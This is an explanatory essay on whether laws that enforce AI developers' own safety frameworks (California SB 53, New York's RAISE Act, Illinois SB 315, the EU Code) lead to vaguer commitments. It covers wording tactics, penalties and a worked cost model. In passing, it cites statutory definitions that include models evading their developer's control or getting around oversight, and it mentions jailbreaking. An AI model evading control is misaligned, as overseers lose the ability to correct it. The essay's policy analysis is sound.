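# Do legally binding, self-authored safety frameworks push AI developers toward vaguer commitments?

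## What the question means and the ideas it needs

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are examples. Most of these companies publish a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from their models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. These frameworks were voluntary at first. Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. New York's RAISE Act also builds on frameworks that the companies write, as does the EU Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

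A self-authored duty is a legal obligation whose content the regulated company writes itself. It is as if drivers set their own speed limits and were fined for exceeding them. A driver who wanted to avoid fines might set a high limit, or write "a reasonable speed" instead of a number.

The hypothesis is that making a company's own plan enforceable causes the company to write fewer or less specific commitments than it would have written voluntarily. This could well be false. Enforceability might not change what companies write, or they might write more because the statute lists topics they used to skip. The evidence has to be indirect because nobody can read the plan a company would have written without the law. It would support the hypothesis if companies loosened the commitments a regulator could most easily enforce when the law came in, while companies outside the law left theirs unchanged.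 It would count against the hypothesis if developers kept their precise commitments, or added new ones, once a breach could cost them money.

A vague framework is little evidence by itself that legal force made it vague, since the voluntary frameworks were already vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding and measures how much a framework covers as well as how firmly it commits the company, but companies did lose points for wording such as "we may consider".

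This worry predates AI regulation. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the criminologist Braithwaite (1982) proposed that governments make companies write their own rules, approve those rules and punish breaches of them. He conceded that companies might write rules that evaded the spirit of the law, or fail to write the rules at all. He suspected that this would be no worse than the evasion of ordinary regulation, but thought the question "can only be answered empirically".

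### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks work as a chain of if-then statements. The developer first picks the risks it will track, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each risk it sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, sets the "High" threshold for biology at the point where a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Developers check whether a model has reached a threshold by running tests, called evaluations, during training, before release and sometimes afterwards. If it has, the developer needs security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and controls on what users can get the model to do. The developer commits to holding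 back the release, or in some frameworks to stopping development, if these safeguards fall short. Governance provisions set out who decides, who checks the decision and how the framework may change.

Not every company includes every link. The research organisation METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the same twelve companies' plans in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that all twelve describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development.

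METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example on September 19 of that year. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), or RSP, sorted models into "AI safety levels", based loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than the safeguards required for their level. It said in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it made this commitment "unilaterally". OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with frameworks of their own.

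At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to do the same. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to publish a framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below them. The thresholds were meant to be precise enough to check: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The commitments carried no penalty. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published frameworks. METR noted that IBM and Samsung had issued similar documents, and Stelling and colleagues listed six signatories that had published nothing. So companies do not always write a substantial plan voluntarily, and some wrote none. This matters for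 the hypothesis because a thin plan written under legal compulsion may still be more than a company would have volunteered.

### Regulation through plans

Laws that require such plans are a form of management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. Technology-based rules apply when the firm acts, for example by requiring a meat plant to install a certain kind of chiller. Performance-based rules apply to the result, for example by limiting *Salmonella* in the meat. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage. The firm must study its own hazards and plan for them, but it chooses its own equipment and methods. Food safety rules known as HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points) work this way. The plant finds the points in its process where it can control contamination,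 sets its own limit for each, and records whether it stays within them.

Coglianese and Lazer argued that the case for this approach is strongest where no single method suits every firm, because firms differ or their technology changes quickly, and where the government cannot easily measure the results. Frontier AI fits both conditions, since the technology changes within months and nobody can count the catastrophes that a safeguard averted.

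How much such a law requires of a firm depends partly on whether the firm must carry out its plan or only make one. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA) requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but leaves them free to ignore the plan. HACCP and SB 53 require both planning and implementation. The hypothesis concerns the duty to implement. As Coglianese and Lazer remarked, this duty gives firms a reason to "obfuscate" what their planning has found.

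The other choice is the content floor, the minimum the law requires a plan to contain. Massachusetts set a low one, requiring a "comprehensive economic and technical evaluation" of ways to reduce toxics. The US Environmental Protection Agency went much further in its rule on chemical accidents, listing eight matters that a plant's operating instructions must address, from initial startup to equipment inspections. Inspectors struggle to judge a plan without being arbitrary when the floor is low, but a very high floor removes the flexibility that justified the approach.

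### What makes a commitment specific

A specific commitment states enough detail, such as a threshold, an action, a date or a responsible person, for an outsider to establish that the developer has broken it. The table shows one invented commitment at four levels of precision.

| Level | The commitment as written | What an outsider would have to show to prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "We take biological risk seriously and work to manage it." | Almost nothing could count as a breach. |
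| 2 | "We will test our models for biological risk where appropriate." | That a test was appropriate, which the company itself decides. |
| 3 | "Before each major release we will test whether the model gives novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon. If it does, we will add strong safeguards first." | That the company released a major model without any test. Whether the help was "meaningful" or the safeguards "strong" remains open to argument. |
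| 4 | "Before releasing any new model, our head of safety will run Test B on it. If it scores above 50%, we will not release it until an outside team has spent 100 hours trying to extract weapon-making instructions and failed. We will publish the score within 30 days of release." | A missing test, a score above 50% with no outside trial, a log showing too few hours, or a late publication. |

A regulator could bring a case at level 3, but much of it would depend on what the adjectives in the commitment mean, while a dispute at level 4 would mostly be about records.

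A commitment can be specific but weak. Changing 50% to 95% in the last promise would make it much weaker but no less specific. The public may also be unable to check a specific commitment, since the score may stay in the company's files. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of an earlier set of promises by AI companies, found that only the commitment on public reporting specified a way for the public to verify what the companies had done.

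Real frameworks mix the levels, sometimes within a paragraph. In the 2023 RSP, Anthropic promised to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" and every three months, and to keep logs of internal use of its more dangerous models for at least 30 days. An auditor could check the three months and the 30 days against a calendar. Effective compute is harder to check, because Anthropic defined it only "roughly", by tracking how capabilities grow. The company also promised to fix newly discovered vulnerabilities "promptly", and gave as an example half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. That example includes a number but is almost impossible to check, because nobody knows how long that time is.

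### How a plan can be loosened

The least conspicuous way to make a commitment vaguer is to change its verb. Stelling and colleagues found that between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in much of its framework. A commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" became a statement that the company "may notify" it. A commitment can also lose its measurements and names while keeping its verb. Google DeepMind had tied one threshold to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020–2024, but the next version compared progress only with "historical rates". The same revision replaced three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function".

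Discretion clauses use a firm verb such as "will" but let the developer judge whether the commitment applies. OpenAI says it "will work with third-parties" to evaluate a model independently, but only if it decides the release warrants deeper testing, and then "when available and feasible". Some clauses make the decision depend partly on competitors. For example, the newer version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a release on the grounds that it adds little to the risk rival models already pose. A developer can also promise to develop a safeguard instead of describing one.

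A company can drop commitments instead of making them vaguer. xAI promised in the February version of its framework that outside experts would test its safeguards, but removed that promise from the August version. Someone who grades only the remaining wording can easily miss such deletions. A plan with three exact promises looks more precise than one with the same three plus ten vague ones, even though its author has promised less. A fair comparison therefore has to count commitments as well as grade them.

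Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy that the law does not cover and publish a leaner document for compliance. Anthropic has had two documents since December 2025, when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) alongside the RSP. Stelling and colleagues scored the RSP because it was the more comprehensive of the two. Whether having two documents amounts to a retreat depends on which promises appear only in the one that no regulator can enforce.

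Finally, the company can keep its commitments precise but make them easy to change. An exact threshold does little to bind the company if it can raise the threshold the week before a model crosses it. All twelve companies in METR's comparison provide for updates, but on very different terms. Anthropic's 2025 policy requires board approval, after consultation with an outside trust, and publication before a change takes effect. Microsoft says it will publish changes "where appropriate".

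xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks before SB 53 took effect. The revisions show how developers can loosen their commitments, but they don't establish whether any law prompted the changes.

### Wording, conduct and risk

Discussions of safety frameworks often conflate how specific a plan is, whether the company follows it, and whether risk falls. Any of these can change without the others changing. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but, as Stelling and colleagues pointed out, released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. A company with a vague framework may run strict tests that it never mentions in public. And a developer can keep a precise promise without reducing risk if it set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

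The laws could push developers toward vaguer commitments and still do good. Suppose a developer makes ten voluntary promises and keeps five. Under threat of a fine, it cuts the list to six and keeps them all. Its framework now covers less, but the developer follows more of it. Whether anyone is safer depends on which four promises it dropped. Evidence about how frameworks are worded therefore cannot settle whether the laws reduce risk. But when the wording becomes vaguer, outsiders can no longer tell from the document what the company will do.

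### When vagueness is honest

Strategic vagueness is imprecise wording that a company chooses in order to reduce its legal exposure. A company may also use imprecise wording because it does not yet know what to commit to. In its first RSP, Anthropic defined safety measures for its current models and the next level up, but left later levels open because any definition would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". Measurement is also difficult. According to the *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, capability thresholds are easier to measure than numerical estimates of risk, but may miss how people will use a system after release. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a discussion in which participants attributed the variety of thresholds to uncertainty in risk modelling. A developer that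 commits to an exact test too early may bind itself to the wrong one.

Where a plan is vague gives some indication of whether the vagueness comes from honest uncertainty. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 74% on information security, where developers can borrow from an established field, but 40% on safeguards against misuse of a released model. Honest uncertainty would produce roughly that pattern. It is a weaker explanation for vagueness about governance, where the best practice would earn 75% and the median company scored 20%, because a company needs no new science to write down which committee decides. Similarly, doubts about how to measure AI progress might explain why Google DeepMind dropped its "2x" figure, but not why it stopped naming its councils.

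## How the laws turn a company's own plan into a legal duty

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework on its website. It also sets a civil penalty for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". California's Attorney General can therefore sue a company for breaking commitments that the company wrote itself. The company's legal risk depends on what the law requires it to promise and how easily it can change those commitments later.

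### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) called "a stricter version of the new law". SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what they had written in their own plans. It would also have required each developer to write a safety protocol detailed enough for a third party to check whether the company was following it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A working group of experts later produced a report on frontier AI policy, and SB 53 adopted key elements of it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

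New York's law changed in a similar way. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, "would bar model releases that pose certain risks" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to revise it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced much of the text with California's and dropped the ban on dangerous releases.

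Neither law now sets a level of risk that a model may not exceed. California's legislature wrote in its findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but it did not make due care a duty. A developer's safety duties therefore come almost entirely from its own framework. SB 1047 would have required even a developer with a vague protocol to avoid unreasonable risk, but if a framework under SB 53 is vague, little else in the law constrains how the company tests its models or decides to release them.

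### Who needs a framework

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two thresholds. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only large ones must have a framework. A well-funded start-up could train one of the world's most capable models and not need a framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

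The framework has to address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evade the control of its developer or user.

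Some voluntary commitments fall outside this definition. For example, many developers' frameworks commit them to track whether a model could automate AI research, but the statute does not list that ability. A developer could argue that it has no legal duty to keep a promise about automated research unless the promise also concerns one of the listed dangers.

### What the framework must contain

A large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics:

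- incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices
- defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying mitigations based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
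- updating the framework, including what triggers an update
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- setting up internal governance to make sure that staff carry out these processes
- managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

The statute requires each company to describe its approach, but it sets no minimum number of tests, level of security or capability threshold that every company must adopt. Suppose one company writes, "We engage outside experts where we judge that they would add value." Another writes that an outside laboratory will test each new frontier model for at least four weeks before release. Both have described their approach to using third parties. The first company could go years without engaging an outside expert and still follow its framework, while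 the second would breach its framework if the laboratory tested a model for only three weeks before release.

Whether a developer even needs a practice on every topic is debatable. The items on governance and on the security of model weights are worded as if it has one. The item on thresholds refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so a company that uses none might argue that saying so is enough to comply. The Attorney General could reply that SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a statement that the company has no thresholds is hardly a protocol.

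A developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards before deployment, but none of California's ten topics requires it to commit to withholding the model if the review goes badly. The most consequential promise in a voluntary framework is probably the one made in Seoul, to hold back a model that remained too dangerous. A developer could delete that promise and still cover all ten topics.

The list may also lead companies to write more. A developer with no public policy on the risks of using its models internally now has to produce one. Large companies that ignored their Seoul pledge to publish a framework must now publish one if they train models above the computing threshold.

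### Checking whether the company follows its plan

SB 53 gives outsiders some material to compare with the framework. When a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, the results, the extent of third-party involvement and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries sent to the office are exempt from public records requests.

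Employees responsible for these risks may know whether a team ran the tests promised in the framework. The law forbids developers to retaliate against these employees for telling the Attorney General about a violation they have reasonable cause to believe occurred. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report.

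The public will often see less than these employees. A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must keep the unredacted text for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe the nature of each redaction and justify it. A company could therefore disclose that a threshold exists but redact the test score that defines it. The redacted score would still bind the company, but an outside reader could not tell whether a model had exceeded it.

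### Changing the plan

Each large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It can also change the framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval or have to give advance notice, and the new version is allowed to be weaker. SB 53 sets no test for an adequate justification, so "our competitors have released similar models" might be enough.

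The statute does not define "material". A court might well treat replacing "will" with "may" in an important commitment as a material change. But a developer could spread such edits over several revisions and call each one minor.

SB 53 also does not settle which version of a framework counts between a change and its publication, which can come up to 30 days later. Suppose a company raises a capability threshold on March 1, releases a model on March 2 that it would have held back under the old threshold, and publishes the new text on March 30. The company would argue that it followed the framework in force on the day of release. The Attorney General could answer that developers must comply with the framework they have published, and that the old text misled the public while it remained on the website.

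A company can set itself a stricter rule than this. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for instance, required the company to publish changes before they took effect. If a developer puts such a rule in the framework it publishes under SB 53, breaking the rule would be a failure to comply with the framework.

### Misleading statements and fines

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The ban covers statements outside the framework, including those in blog posts, interviews and model cards. So a developer that moves a promise from its legal framework to a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic's FCF makes possible, does not put the promise wholly beyond the law. A company that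 advertised a strict voluntary policy while secretly ignoring it would risk a penalty. The ban would be much less useful against a company that made a promise sincerely and openly dropped it a year later.

The ban does not cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. But a developer that misses a precise commitment through an honest mistake has still failed to comply with its framework, and SB 53 has no good-faith defence for that. Good faith could at most reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

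A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the companies that train the leading models are far larger. The statute does not explain how to count violations, so a developer that promised to test ten models and tested none might face one claim or ten.

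### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the summary of his signing statement in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three states' approach by arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Coglianese and Lazer make a similar general case for regulating through plans. Braithwaite had proposed that the government approve each company's rules, but none of the three states requires this.

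New York's legislators kept the ten topics but changed the words that introduce them. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework to describe "in detail how the large frontier developer handles" each topic. For outside testing, this wording suggests an account of what a company's staff actually do, whereas a company can describe how it "approaches" testing by stating a general attitude. The Act does not define "in detail", but the phrase gives the state a reason to reject a framework that covers a topic in one sentence.

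New York also has a regulator that could specify how much detail a framework needs. The Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by charges on the large developers, and authorises it to adopt rules to implement the law. The office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules about incident reporting but has no stated power to make rules about what frameworks contain.

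The enacted RAISE Act is also weaker than the original bill in other ways. It omits the original's third-party audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

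Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires an annual independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify this requirement as the law's main advance on the other two. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also included annual independent audits, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex, but the final text does not.

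The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's weaker wording, under which developers describe how they "approach" the ten topics. But from 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted framework and any other material reasonably needed for the audit. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, and explain any material deviations. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which it also sends to the Attorney General.

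A developer can hardly break a promise to hire experts "where we judge that they would add value", so an auditor has little to check. But the Illinois audit must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has named senior staff to implement its duties and given them the power to do so. A developer cannot avoid that part of the audit by writing a vaguer framework.

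Developers may end up writing their frameworks to satisfy the strictest state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have in effect created a national standard, because the leading models operate in all three states. If developers publish one framework for the whole country, it will have to be as detailed as New York requires from January 2027. They could instead publish a separate framework for each state, but that would invite comparisons between the documents.

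### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models a general duty to evaluate those models and to assess and mitigate their "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and applies no revenue test. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign it must show compliance another way.

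The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to write and implement a framework, and sets much higher minimum requirements for its content than the state laws do. Every signatory must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk and justify them, describe the safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when their models will reach the next tier. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable under its own criteria.

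Providers still write those criteria themselves, so they have considerable freedom over how strict to be. They have less room to be vague, because the tiers must be measurable and the European AI Office receives the unredacted framework. The public may see less than in California, because signatories only have to publish a summarised version, and only when that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

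Vagueness also has a different legal effect in the EU. A Californian developer that deletes a promise from its framework removes a legal duty, but a European provider must still mitigate systemic risk under Article 55 and now has a weaker document to show that it does. The maximum EU fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The four regimes compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
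|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content floor | A description of how the developer "approaches" ten topics | A description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" the same ten topics | Same as California | Measurable risk tiers with justifications, safeguards and forecasts, covering at least four named risks |
| Who reviews the plan | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue | A state office, which may require developers to submit their frameworks; the Attorney General can sue | An independent auditor; the Attorney General can sue | The European AI Office |
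| Outside audit | None | None | Every year | No compliance audit, but outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |
| Changes to the plan | Developer publishes material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Same as California | Same as California | Provider logs and explains each change and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
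| Enforceable from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2, 2026 |

In early December 2026, California is the only one of the three states that can penalise a company for departing from its framework. Evidence from 2026 about how developers responded to state law mostly concerns SB 53, although companies writing their frameworks that year knew New York's law was coming and that the EU's powers would begin in August.

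Developers may also doubt that the state laws will last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating it anyway.

### Whether a very thin plan breaks the law

A developer whose framework omitted one of the ten topics would violate any of the three state laws once that law's framework duty applied, because each penalises failure to publish "a compliant document". A framework that covers every topic in a single general sentence is a harder case.

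In California, the Attorney General could make several arguments against such a document. The legislature defined frameworks as protocols, which implies procedures that someone could follow. It found that some developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient", and it directed that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The developer would reply that SB 53 does not require detail. It could add that New York's legislators, working from nearly the same text, inserted the words "in detail", which would be unnecessary if a description already had to be detailed. That point is suggestive at best, since New York's drafting is not evidence of what California's legislature intended a few months earlier.

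A framework of ten general sentences would therefore probably not comply with New York's law but might comply with California's. Illinois's law is worded no more strictly than California's, but an auditor would have to report on whether the framework met it. The framework would clearly fall short of the EU Code because it would contain no measurable tiers.

Few large companies would be likely to publish anything so short. A more realistic thin plan would run to 20 pages, cover every topic and describe committees, reviews and types of test at length, but leave each decision to the company's judgement. Such a plan would probably satisfy all three states' laws, even New York's. A developer can describe in detail how a committee meets, what it reads and who sits on it without binding it to any particular decision.

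## Why a company might write less when its words are enforceable

A company can easily comply with a plan that leaves every decision to its own judgement. A developer that writes a stricter plan takes on a legal risk it could have avoided, so it needs a reason to write one.

### What a commitment costs and what it earns

The expected legal cost of a commitment is a product:

**chance of a breach × chance that someone detects and proves it × (penalty + side effects)**

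The side effects are whatever else follows from a proved breach, such as legal fees, lost customers and further lawsuits.

Precise wording makes a company more likely to break a commitment and makes the breach easier to prove. A company that promises to test every model for four weeks may break that promise because a laboratory falls behind or a release date moves, and the dates would then prove the breach. It would rarely break a promise to test "where appropriate".

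A company may be unlikely to be caught breaking a commitment, however it is worded. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic check on compliance and relies on the media, whistleblowers and the Attorney General.

Commitments also bring benefits. Customers, recruits and officials may trust a company more if it says exactly what it will do. A public promise can also keep the company's own staff working toward it. Holden Karnofsky led the work on the 2026 version of Anthropic's voluntary policy, the RSP. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he credits the earlier version with making the company's models harder to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards. This needed help from many teams with other priorities, and he thinks most of the pressure came from everyone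 knowing that the leadership had publicly declared the goal. A company can get this kind of benefit without the threat of a fine, as long as the goal is clear enough for people to tell whether it was met.

Promises can also shape later rules. Anthropic (2026) says that its RSP led rivals to adopt similar frameworks and informed the EU Code and the laws in California and New York. Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do. A company that already runs an expensive test may welcome a law that makes its rivals run it too. Once the law has passed, though, the company has already gained part of this benefit, while its promises have just begun to expose it to legal risk.

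### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a developer is choosing between the two promises about outside testing compared earlier: to have each new model tested in an outside laboratory for at least four weeks, or to use outside experts "where we judge that they would add value".

The company intends to keep whichever promise it makes. It would still break the specific one in one year out of five, and the state would detect and prove a quarter of those breaches. The company could break the vague promise only by never considering outside experts, which is unlikely and very hard to prove.

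| | Specific promise | Vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach in a year | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that the state detects and proves it | 25% | 4% |
| Chance of a proved breach in a year | 5% | 0.2% |
| Expected yearly cost if a proved breach costs $1 million | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected yearly cost if a proved breach costs $500 million | $25 million | $1 million |

Vague wording saves the company $48,000 a year if the $1 million fine is the only cost of a proven breach. The saving rises to $24 million a year if lost customers and lawsuits would bring the total cost to $500 million.

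Suppose the specific promise earns the company $5 million a year more than the vague one, through customers who want assurance and engineers who take the test seriously. The company should then write the specific promise if it faces only the fine, and the vague one if it faces the larger loss. The vague promise becomes the better choice once a proved breach costs more than about $104 million. Even if a court counted fifty separate violations and imposed the maximum fine for each, the fines would total less than half that amount.

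For the largest developers, the fine is tiny. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

A fine of this size would not make the company keep its promise either. Suppose that by skipping the laboratory's test it could release a model four weeks sooner and earn an extra $40 million. Even if the state were certain to find out, the company would come out $39 million ahead. If it instead stood to lose $500 million and had a one in four chance of being caught, the expected loss would be $125 million, and skipping the test would no longer be profitable.

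Heavier penalties therefore give a company reason to take more care as well as to write less, since either reduces its exposure. If it booked the laboratory earlier and tracked each test, it might cut its chance of a slip from 20% to 2%. The expected legal cost of the specific promise would then fall from $25 million to $2.5 million a year. On these figures, the company would keep the specific wording as long as the extra care cost less than $3.5 million a year. So a large penalty makes companies vague only if careful compliance would cost them more than they lose by being vague.

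### Where a large loss might come from

If the fine is too small to matter, the hypothesis depends on the other consequences of a violation. A developer found to have broken its safety framework could lose government contracts. Investors might sue it for misleading them, and people injured by a model might use the finding in their own cases. OpenAI's objection to SB 53 was about legal process. *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports the company's warning that legislators could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", after the California environmental law that Albergotti blames for long court battles over housing. The comparison is loose, since only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, but it suggests that the company was worried about litigation.

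A legal department may treat any proved violation as unacceptable, whatever the fine, rather than weigh the odds. The lawyer who approves a precise promise takes the blame if the company breaks it, but gets little credit for the trust the promise earns. If developers' lawyers think this way, even a $1 million penalty could lead to vaguer wording.

However, critics can punish a broken promise without any law. In an online discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, with no regulator involved, a commenter agreed that Anthropic should avoid misleading statements but feared that it "might solve this problem by just making less statements". If public embarrassment is the main penalty for a breach, companies had a reason to be vague before the laws existed, and the laws strengthen that reason only to the extent that they make breaches easier to prove or more embarrassing.

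### What theories of regulation lead one to expect

Ayres and Braithwaite revised and expanded Braithwaite's proposal for enforced self-regulation in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their model, the company's own compliance staff do most of the daily enforcement, backed by the state. Coglianese and Lazer draw on the book to identify two advantages of letting firms write rules: firms know most about their own risks, and managers are more likely to see their own organisation's rules as reasonable and therefore follow them.

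In Ayres and Braithwaite's model of enforced self-regulation, the main protection against vagueness is government approval of each company's rules, because an agency can reject rules too vague to enforce. California's SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks but doesn't require the state to approve those frameworks. If SB 53 produces vague frameworks, that would therefore be weak evidence against Ayres and Braithwaite's model.

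The book also argues that regulators should begin with persuasion and move to heavier sanctions only if a company won't cooperate. A developer could then make precise promises without risking heavy sanctions for an honest slip, though it would still face them for a deliberate or repeated breach. California's Attorney General could choose to enforce SB 53 this way, but a company writing its first framework under the law couldn't know whether that would happen.

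Coglianese and Lazer use a small calculation to show how enforcement can backfire. A firm thinks there is a 10% chance that planning will uncover an improvement worth $1 million to it. Planning is therefore worth $100,000 on average, and the firm will do it if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that helps only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the average value of planning drops to minus $100,000. The firm stops planning, and the public loses any benefit from the improvement the firm would have made willingly.

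SB 53 requires large developers to have a plan, so they cannot avoid commitments by writing nothing. But if the regulator cannot evaluate how firms plan, Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to produce plans that minimise their own costs instead of maximising the benefit to society. For example, a developer might avoid defining a test whose result could oblige it to buy expensive security.

Companies face this temptation even without a law. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund repeat one of the reasons Anthropic gave for rewriting its voluntary policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, a model that reached a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Any costly promise that a company takes seriously creates this pressure, and legal force adds to it.

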